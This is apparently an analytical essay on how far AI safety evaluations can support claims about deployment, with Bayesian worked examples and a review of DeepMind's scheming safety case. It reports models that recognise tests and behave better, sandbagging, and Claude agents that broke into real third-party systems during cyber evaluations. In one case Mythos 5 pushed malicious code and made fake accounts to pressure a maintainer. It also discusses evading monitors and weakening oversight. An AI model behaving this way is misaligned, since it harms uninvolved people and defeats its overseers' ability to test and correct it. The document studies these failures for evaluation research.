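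Kaur also compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with a sample of 9,089 real user queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the user queries, so they don't represent ordinary use, though they were never meant to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

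To get from the test to the deployment, one has to assume some link between them. For example, suppose that no kind of task is more than $c$ times as common in deployment as in the test. Then

$$\text{harm rate in deployment} \le c \times \text{harm rate in the test}$$

With $c = 10$, the test bound of 0.57% from 520 clean prompts becomes a deployment bound of 5.7%. To lower the deployment bound to the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention, testers would need a test bound of 0.01%, which takes almost 30,000 clean trials.

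No value of $c$ is large enough if the test omits some kind of task. If 1% of the agent's work is of a kind the testers never tried, the trials cannot bring the bound on its overall harm rate below 1%.

Conventional software has the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. But they cite industrial projects in which testers matched the test cases to real use, and the predictions proved accurate in later operation.

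Tests for dangerous abilities can seldom match deployment, since testers can't sample from real sabotage or real attacks. They use proxy tasks instead. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists extrapolating from these tasks to the deployment as a separate step. Running more trials measures proxy performance more precisely, but the extrapolation needs separate evidence, such as a record of how well proxy performance has predicted performance on the real task in other models.

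## Passes that would have occurred even if the model were unsafe

A pass is weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would probably have passed too. Rescoring or combining the results can't fix this because, as Kaur points out, processing them can't add information about the model that the tests did not collect.

In the coding-agent example, a model that would sabotage the code passed with a probability of 0.7. In a real evaluation, this probability can rise if the testers draw out too little of the model's ability, if the developer trained the model on the tests or similar ones, or if the model recognises the tests and behaves well during them. Each of these problems can affect a whole suite of tests at once, so they are more damaging than bad luck on a single test.

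### Weak elicitation

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then tested the same model with better scaffolding, the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works. The model exploited 71% of the overflows on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. If the safety criterion had been a score below 10%, the model would have passed the original test even though it already had the ability.

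*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. This is too strong as a general claim, because testers can say how much evidence a pass provides if they have used positive controls to measure how often their procedure catches models with the ability. But positive controls are models that the testers made dangerous, so they only have abilities that the testers know how to teach. Barnett and Thiergart observe that testers cannot train a model on examples that nobody has. Training on demonstrations may therefore fail to draw out, for example, an ability to find a type of vulnerability that no human has thought of.

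How much this matters depends on who would use the ability. If the worry is misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, and they can give themselves advantages, such as using a version without safety training. If the worry is that the model will act on its own, as with the coding agent, testers have to be as good at drawing out its abilities as the model is at using them, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they are.

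### Training on the tests

One of Kaur's three conditions for generalising from a test to deployment is that a pass should reflect some lasting property of the model instead of its "having learned to pass". Philosophers of science have a similar long-running argument about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when somebody built the theory to fit it.

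John Worrall holds that how far evidence supports a theory depends on whether anyone used it to construct the theory, not on when it was discovered. His best-known historical case is the wave theory of light that Augustin Fresnel submitted for a French prize in 1818. The theory implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a small disc's shadow, and an experiment found it. Worrall argued that the judges gave this result no more weight than already known diffraction patterns that the theory also explained, although textbooks present it as a triumph of prediction. By contrast, a creationist who says that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them can accommodate any fossil. In Worrall's view, evidence used in this way can show which version of a general theory to prefer if the general theory is true, but it does not support the general theory itself.

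Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober defended a weaker position in 2004, based on overfitting. Data contain random errors, and a sufficiently flexible equation can pass through every point by fitting the errors too, which makes it predict new data badly. Someone who sees only that an equation fits well cannot tell whether this has happened. If the equation also predicts data that its author did not use, that is evidence against overfitting. Prediction is therefore better evidence than fit in many cases, but only because it indicates that the equation was not overfitted. If we could inspect the equation and see that it was no more flexible than the data warranted, it would not matter whether it had predicted the data or been fitted to them.

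Suppose a developer trains a model on 400 sabotage-related tasks until it behaves well on all of them, then tests it on those tasks and 100 new ones. Worrall would not count the 400 passes as support for the claim that the training removed the tendency to sabotage. Hitchcock and Sober could count them if the developer had some other way to check that the model had not simply learned the right responses to those tasks. Without such a check, they would rely on the 100 new tasks.

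The two positions lead to much the same advice here, and a Bayesian can agree with both, because training a model on a test changes the model. Adding an epicycle to a theory doesn't change the planets, so a Bayesian can reasonably ignore the theory's history once its prior and predictions are settled. But a model's history matters because it helps determine how probable a pass was. If a safe model passes with probability 0.98 and an unsafe one with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1.6. If training on the test raises the unsafe model's probability of passing to 0.97, the ratio falls to 1.01, and the pass provides almost no evidence of safety.

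New tasks help only if they differ from the old ones in ways that matter. If all 500 tasks in a benchmark come from the same 20 templates, holding back 100 at random leaves the model familiar with every template. Holding back five whole templates would be a better test, and a drop in performance on them would be evidence that the model had learned the tests.

A similar problem can arise with the safety theory itself. A developer who sees the scores and then proposes a theory to explain them has accommodated the results in the ordinary philosophical sense, even if no one trained the model on the tests. The developer can apply Hitchcock and Sober's remedy directly by using the theory to predict the results of a new evaluation before running it.

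### The limit set by a shared cause

Let $a$ be the probability that an unsafe model recognises the whole suite and behaves well throughout because of it. If it does not, let it fail each test with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then passes all $n$ tests with probability

$$P(n \text{ passes} \mid \text{unsafe}) = a + (1-a)(1-p)^n$$

The last term shrinks towards 0 as the number of tests grows, but the total never falls below $a$. If a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety can never exceed $1/a$, and with even prior odds the credence in safety can never exceed

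$$\frac{1}{1+a}$$

The table gives the credence in safety after a run of passes. The starting credence is 0.5, and an unsafe model that does not recognise the suite fails one test in 100.

| Passes | $a = 0$ | $a = 0.2$ | $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| No limit on tests | 1 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Rushby's formula for a system that may be free of faults has the same form, but its constant term is the probability that the system has no faults. The constant term here comes from unsafe models that recognise the test suite and would therefore pass any number of tests.

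A higher prior raises the ceiling but does not remove it. From a prior of 0.9, the credence in safety can reach at most 0.98 if $a$ is 0.2 and 0.91 if $a$ is 0.9. Reaching 0.999 would require $a$ to be below 0.01. Kaur makes a related point using information theory. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that someone is testing it, the testers see only behavior that policy produces, which limits what all the tests together can reveal.

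The limit depends on the test results sharing a cause. Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.9 probability of recognising each test, independently of the others. It always behaves well on the tests it recognises and fails one in 100 of the rest. Its chance of failing any one test is then one in 1,000, so testers need about ten times as many tests to learn as much, but enough tests would still show whether the model is safe. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Recognition varies from prompt to prompt, but when every test has the same artificial style, a model that can recognise one can probably recognise most of them.

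The same formula covers the other two causes if $a$ is defined more broadly, as the probability that the scaffolding used throughout the suite was too weak to reveal a dangerous ability, or that training taught the model how to respond to every task in the suite. A developer can lower $a$ by combining methods that are unlikely to fail together, such as testing with different scaffolding and examining the model's internal workings. Adding more tests of the same kind only affects the other term.

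### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. It would make the hypothesis that a model is "safe only when tested", the AI counterpart of grue, realistic.

Many existing tests are easy to recognise as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a detector classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations with users. Tests that simulated deployment were much harder to recognise, with rates on three measures of evaluation awareness within 2.6 times those of real use.

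*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes between a model's awareness of being tested that comes from the environment and awareness that comes from the task. Testers can make the environment more realistic, for instance by improving the simulated replies from users and tools. But many of the risks they care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model that knew enough about its situation could reasonably suspect a test whenever it was given one of these tasks, however realistic the environment.

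The newest models often do suspect that they are being evaluated. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The Chinese report also mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem).

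A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI results for two Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and the later Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone relying on what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

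None of these figures is an estimate of $a$. If a model considered in every test that it might be under evaluation but behaved as it would have otherwise, $a$ would be 0. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says the model's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

For its system card, the company had an investigator review transcripts from automated behavioural audits with the help of interpretability tools, which give a partial view of a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate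 of the size or direction of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because readers need both to work out how much evidence the passes provide.

### Updating on everything learned

When a model passes an evaluation and remarks that the situation looks like a test, the testers learn both that it passed and that it made the remark. Okasha and Thébault stress in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* that a Bayesian must update on the logically strongest thing learned. They regard this as part of the definition of Bayesian updating, not as optional advice. If the testers update only on the pass, their new credence that the model made the remark will usually be below 1, even though they have just learned that it did.

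Okasha and Thébault adapt an example from Rosenkrantz to show how much the extra information can matter. Five guests hang up their hats at a dinner party, and the theory is that each will leave with someone else's hat. An observer learns that the first four guests have all left with the wrong hat, which follows from the theory and so confirms it. If the guests took hats at random, the probability of the theory rises from 44/120, or about 0.37, to 44/53, or about 0.83.

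But suppose the observer learns exactly which hats they took. Guests 1 and 2 have swapped hats, and so have guests 3 and 4. The first four still all have the wrong hat, but the only hat left is guest 5's own, so the theory is false.

A model's remark about a test won't refute a safety theory, but it can reverse the effect of a pass. Suppose that a safe model always passes and makes the remark 30% of the time. An unsafe model passes and makes the remark 60% of the time, passes without it 10% of the time, and fails the other 30%. With even prior odds, the credences are:

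| What the testers learn | Likelihood ratio for "safe" | Credence in "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed | 1/0.7 = 1.4 | 0.59 |
| It passed and said this looked like a test | 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 | 0.33 |
| It passed and said nothing about a test | 0.7/0.1 = 7 | 0.88 |

A pass alone raises the probability that the model is safe, but a pass in which the model said the scenario looked like a test lowers it. A developer that published the pass and left out the remark would lead readers to become more confident in the model's safety when the full result should make them less confident.

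I made up these percentages to show that a reversal is possible, and others would give a different result. If the remark were equally common among safe and unsafe models that pass, it would not affect the credence in "safe". If unsafe models tended to recognise tests without saying so, silence would be the worse sign. For example, suppose the unsafe model made the remark in 10% of cases and passed silently in 60%. A pass with the remark would then raise the credence in "safe" to 0.75, while a silent pass would raise it only to 0.54. The results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest that testers should not assume a silent model has failed to recognise the test.

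To know which set of numbers is more accurate, testers have to find out whether believing it is being tested changes how a model behaves.

### Experiments that vary the belief

The simplest experiment is to tell the model it is being tested and see what changes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a bad one. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause, and Claude models often did so while insisting that they were being accurate.

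The researchers then added a sentence at the start of the prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias fell for almost every model they tried. It nearly vanished for Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a model with the fault would have come close to passing if it had believed it was being tested. Most models showed few clear signs of believing this in the original version, which is probably why the experiment found the fault.

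A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its behavior more than its belief that it is being tested. *HarvestBench* (2026) puts AI agents in a game where they can avoid killing animals at some disadvantage to themselves. Telling the agents only that the game was an evaluation reduced the share of animals killed by Claude Sonnet from 19% to 10%. Telling them that the treatment of animals would affect the score reduced it to below 1% for both models tested. A model that suspects an *alignment* evaluation, as Mythos 5.2 did, is closer to the second situation than to the first.

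Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about such results in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models behaved well only for graders, the second message should not have had a similar effect to the first. Some of the improvement may come from making the stakes more prominent, and the same could be true of the effect of the sentence that Betley and colleagues added.

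The effects also varied widely. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change. Describing the request as hypothetical made Qwen2-7B comply 30 percentage points more often. Most of these models are small, so the averages may not generalize to the strongest current ones. But the experiment shows that believing a situation is unreal can make a model behave worse, in which case a test would exaggerate the danger rather than hide it.

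Another approach is to change the model's internal state instead of its instructions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in real use. When they adjusted its internal activity to make it treat the situation as real use, it added type hints less often. If this worked as well on models that had learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, a pass obtained this way would have a lower $a$ than an ordinary one. But a model deliberately trained to behave this way may be easier to adjust.

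According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. They would therefore mention tests less often, whether or not they had recognised one.

Together, these experiments make it hard to maintain that $a$ is 0, since some models clearly behave better when they believe they are being tested. But the experiments do not provide a value for $a$, because they concern biased estimates, animals in a game and single harmful requests, whereas $a$ is the probability that a model that would do serious harm passes an entire suite.

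### Incidents in which the surroundings were real

In 2026, several models mistakenly treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

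SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes the latest incident to come to light, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, then tried and failed eight times to abandon the exercise. It then found a third party's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, and viewed someone's personal information. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated organisation. When Anthropic later questioned the model about the case, the model never said this was likely.

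The evaluators had told these models that nothing was real, so the models were only partly at fault. But Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security, together with "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

In a separate incident, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately allowed it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

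Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code, gave it a summary of its work so far, and added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even after 16 additions, it went on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

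Changing what the model said about its situation did little to change its behaviour, so its supposed belief that it was in a simulation looks more like an excuse than a cause. But the follow-up experiments were also simulations, and a model that noticed this might have had a better reason to continue. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

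Six of the seven models included in the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that an attack would harm real people. All six would have passed an evaluation made up of such questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If they are right, this is the problem of training on material similar to the test, since the questions resemble the training and the long tasks do not.

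The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. From reading its reasoning, the researchers think part of the improvement may come from its greater awareness that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such awareness generally led models not to attack. Its clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same record from a model that showed no such awareness.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. The incidents support this, since models have called real systems simulations and then attacked them. It would also be inconsistent for a developer to dismiss a failure because the model knew that nothing was real, but cite a pass from the same test as evidence of safety.

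## How evaluation results are used to support a deployment claim

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not share. They set out the argument step by step, named many of its weaknesses and released the evaluations, so outsiders can trace the argument from the test results to the conclusion. A team led by Stephen Barrett traced it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

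### DeepMind's argument and its tests

DeepMind's central premise is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness. A model has situational awareness if it knows roughly what it is and how people are using it, and can act on that knowledge.

The safety theory T is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, and the deployment claim D is that it will not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. To infer D from T, DeepMind needs the premise that such harm requires both abilities. Testing the model cannot establish this premise, so DeepMind supports it by comparing AI models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The stealth a model needs therefore depends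 on how closely people watch it, and a model that nobody watches needs none.

The evidence for T comes from 16 evaluations, five of them on stealth. In one, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, and the reviewers found these two results the most informative. The other three involved breaking rules strategically over a long task, patterns of oversight, and influencing people's decisions. Results on the last were less reassuring, since current models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

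The other 11 evaluations tested situational awareness, and DeepMind concluded that the model failed there too. Nine of the 11 were variations on one puzzle, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without editing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. Benchmarks with hundreds of prompts written from a few templates have the same problem. DeepMind had few human results to compare with the model's, and warned that they "should be taken with a pinch of salt". It also called its pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

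### Lacking at least one ability

A safety argument looks robust if it only requires the model to lack at least one of two abilities, because testers can be wrong about one ability and still reach the right conclusion. Suppose that after the tests, testers have a credence of 0.1 that the model has enough stealth and 0.2 that it has enough situational awareness. If the two are independent, the credence that it has both is 0.02, so the credence that it lacks at least one is 0.98.

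But independence is an extra assumption. The two credences alone only give a range for the chance of having both, where S is stealth and A is awareness:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;P(S)+P(A)-1\bigr) \;\le\; P(S \wedge A) \;\le\; \min\bigl(P(S),\,P(A)\bigr)$$

With these numbers, the chance that the model has both abilities is between 0 and 0.1. It is 0.1 if every model with enough stealth also has enough awareness, which is plausible because it is hard to hide from overseers without knowing anything about them. The credence that the model lacks at least one ability is then 0.90, no higher than the credence that it lacks enough stealth. The chance that it has both is five times as large as it would be if the abilities were independent.

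The tests can also go wrong together. A model needs some awareness to recognise a test and some stealth to underperform deliberately (sandbag) without being caught, so a model with both abilities is the most likely to fail both sets of tests on purpose. If there is a 5% chance that this happened, the two abilities are otherwise independent, and the overall credences in them stay at 0.1 and 0.2, the chance that the model has both rises from 0.02 to about 0.06, of which sandbagging accounts for 0.05.

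The reviewers also doubted that lacking one ability is enough. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find what it needs to know in its instructions, and an aware model with no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks *both* abilities. With the same numbers, the credence that it lacks both is 0.72 if the abilities are independent and 0.80 if every stealthy model is also aware. Correlation raises the credence in this stricter claim, whereas it lowered the credence in the original one, but even 0.80 is well below 0.98.

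### What the reviewers made of the scores

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used the Assurance 2.0 framework, and one of its creators, Robin Bloomfield, was on the team. The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid groupthink, and their notes from that stage already included many of their eventual objections.

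Two of them then weighed the evaluations using confirmation theory and gave the results in words.

| Claim | How far the evidence confirms it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderately |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderately |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
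| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderately |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

Under Bayes' theorem, the test results support claims about how the model did on the tests more strongly than claims about what it can do in deployment. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself in single sessions, but in deployment it would have tools, memory and a stream of information about the company, so it might be stealthy there even if it wasn't in the tests. The numbers below are invented.

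| Hypothesis | Before the tests | Probability of failing the stealth tasks | After the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy in the tests and in deployment | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Stealthy only in deployment | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Not stealthy in either | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The likelihood ratio for "not stealthy in the tests" is 9.5, but for "not stealthy in deployment" it is only about 1.8. More tasks of the same kind could rule out the hypothesis in the top row, but they would leave the odds between the other two unchanged, so the credence that the model is not stealthy in deployment could never exceed 0.75. To raise it above that, DeepMind would have to test the model with the tools and memory it will have in deployment.

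The reviewers gave three reasons for not publishing numbers of their own: the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tasks measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. The first two reasons are good, but the third is less convincing because those disputes are about the likelihoods. Someone who doubts that the results carry over gives the middle row a higher prior than someone who thinks they do.

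The two reviewers who did the weighing said it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". They recommended the exercise to other reviewers if time permits. This fits Brössel and Huber's complaint that people must settle the relevant probabilities before they can work out whether evidence confirms a claim. The exercise also left some questions about the evidence open, since the reviewers treat the tasks on oversight patterns and on swaying decisions as close to neutral in one appendix and as weak evidence *against* DeepMind's claim in another.

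### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had not required much stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a change went through a privileged system and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, without anyone having to hide anything.

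These examples are less decisive than they look because both were accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that has a harmful aim and must keep people from noticing it. Knight Capital's loss also doesn't meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers had to supply this definition because the safety case has none. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and the CrowdStrike failure probably wouldn't count as one.

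Even so, the CrowdStrike case damages the argument. One of DeepMind's supporting claims is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, but by the reviewers' definition they did. If controls can miss a mistake that nobody tried to hide, a model may need far less stealth than the most capable humans to get deliberate sabotage past those controls. DeepMind's text also limits the conclusion to severe harm through scheming, while its diagram of the argument covers any severe harm by a misaligned model, which would include accidents.

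DeepMind's evidence that harm requires situational awareness is also weak. DeepMind cites two works as expert consensus. According to the reviewers, one supports the view that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness but doesn't specify how much, and the other also describes ways AI systems can go wrong without situational awareness.

Doubt about what harm requires can matter more than the test scores. If the credence that harm requires both abilities is 0.8, and the credence that the model lacks at least one of them is 0.98, the argument guarantees a credence of only 0.78 in the deployment claim. Evaluations that made it certain that the model lacked at least one ability would raise that minimum to 0.80.

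### Three counter-cases and DeepMind's position

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will happen.

The first objection in the counter-case is sandbagging, which DeepMind listed as a possible problem but took no steps to rule out. Another is that the awareness tasks record only what the model did. If the model doesn't edit the configuration file, it may not have noticed that it could, or it may have noticed and decided not to. The reviewers add that tests of stealth will work only for a limited time, since a sufficiently stealthy model will by definition defeat them. The tests would then stop distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones at about the time when people most needed them to.

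A further counter-case is that human oversight may fail. DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. AI models work faster than employees and produce more than people can check, and every copy of a model may have the same flaw. Reviewers grow tired, or come to trust a system that is usually right. If the model also helps to write the monitoring software, it could weaken the oversight that the argument relies on, perhaps to benefit a more capable successor.

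The remaining objection is that testing the product is never enough by itself. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries also require evidence about the organisation and its processes. For example, a company could test one version of a model and deploy a slightly different one, or relax its oversight under commercial pressure after testing.

Some of the reviewers' demands are too strong for a Bayesian. The reviewers fault DeepMind for the "absence of a proof for lack of sandbagging", but nobody could supply such a proof, and good evidence would be enough. Whether their standard was fair also depends on what the safety case was for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment, and they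 applied the standards appropriate to a case used that way.

Before the review, DeepMind explained what it had meant by its top-level claim, and it later had the chance to comment on a draft. The published review includes no reply from the company. DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including sandbagging, the small number of human comparisons and the risk that companies will watch AI models less closely than employees. It considered these important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

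### Putting a probability on the conclusion

DeepMind described Gemini 2.5 Pro as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming but gave no probability. Barrett and colleagues use a fragment of the cyberattack case to show how hard it would be to calculate one. The claim in this fragment is that people would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitors to notice the attack within one day, the safety team to revise its safety case within five more days, and the company to shut the model down within one more day.

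For illustration, they assigned credences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to these three parts, and further credences to the assumptions connecting the evidence to the conclusion. Multiplying all the credences gave 0.2 for the fragment. Adding up the doubts instead gave 0, because the doubts came to more than 1. The two methods give nearly the same result when every part is close to certain, but few judgements about future attacks are that certain.

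Only multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods do. The sum of the doubts gives a valid minimum however the parts are related. In this fragment, the monitoring, the revisions and the shutdown may depend on the same people and budget, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. They are therefore more likely to all succeed than multiplication implies. Correlation has the opposite effect in DeepMind's argument, because only one of the two abilities has to be missing. Supporting one claim with several different arguments would also help less if the arguments were likely to fail together.

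Both methods also penalise thoroughness. A team that notices another necessary assumption and adds it to the case lowers the calculated confidence, even though the team has been more honest about what the case depends on. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

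A further difficulty is that a safety case can involve two different probabilities, the chance of harm that it claims and the confidence that the claim is right. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose record suggests that such predictions are right 95% of the time. A developer who is 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.1% has not shown that the overall chance is that low. If the claim is wrong and the chance is really 10%, the overall chance comes to as much as

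$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%, six times the limit. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the safety case is mistaken.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend calculating confidence mainly for less critical systems. The calculation is therefore least reliable for catastrophic risks, where decision-makers would most want it. Barrett and colleagues still found that trying to estimate the numbers improved the safety case. The later reviewers similarly valued the process of weighing evidence more than its results.

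### Stating the assumptions instead

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, the three main assumptions are that threat modelling is complete, proxy tasks are valid and elicitation is full. These resemble Clymer and colleagues' conditions for an inability argument. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found problems with all three.

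Here too, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about evaluations for misuse than about evaluations for a model acting on its own, because such a model might cause harm by a route that doesn't require the skills in the proxy tasks. DeepMind's argument is about a model acting on its own, which may be why it is weakest where it connects tests to deployment.

Predicting the safety of future models requires more assumptions. The evaluations must detect warning signs that appear before the dangerous ability does, and the gap must be long enough for the developer to notice and stop. DeepMind sensibly limited its case to immediate successors within four months. But the reviewers point out that companies are trying to build situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other minds into their models, because these make the products more useful. An argument that a model lacks an ability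 won't hold for long if its developer is trying to add that ability.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt AI development if evaluations showed unacceptable danger or if developers couldn't justify the assumptions behind them. They also hold that nobody should draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests unless those assumptions are justified. A Bayesian would disagree with the second point, because a doubtful assumption weakens the evidence without making it worthless, as in the reviewers' verdict of "weak confirmation". But for a release that could cause a catastrophe, weak confirmation should probably lead to the same decision as no confirmation.

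They recommend running evaluations even when the assumptions fail. This makes sense because a developer needs all those assumptions to infer safety from a low score, but can often infer danger from a high one without them.

### Which claims about Claude Mythos 5.2 depend on evaluations

Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's reasons for releasing the model vary with the type of risk and are only partly based on tests of the model.

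| Risk | Evidence from evaluating the model | Other evidence and protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Shows high ability | Filters on requests; checks on who may use Mythos |
| Novel biological weapons | Exercises with expert teams | Judgement about where the threshold lies |
| Rapid acceleration of AI research | Tests of research ability | Measurements of the company's own pace of development |
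| Harm from misalignment | Sandbox tests, behavioural audits, outside tests | Monitoring, transcript reviews, interpretability, experience with earlier models |

A deployment claim can no longer rest on a model's inability to help with cyberattacks. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of 1,829 previously published ones. The claim therefore depends on the filters and access rules. When Fable's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers it. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. This drop would be expected whether the filters had become more accurate or more lenient, and only tests with requests known to be dangerous can distinguish the two.

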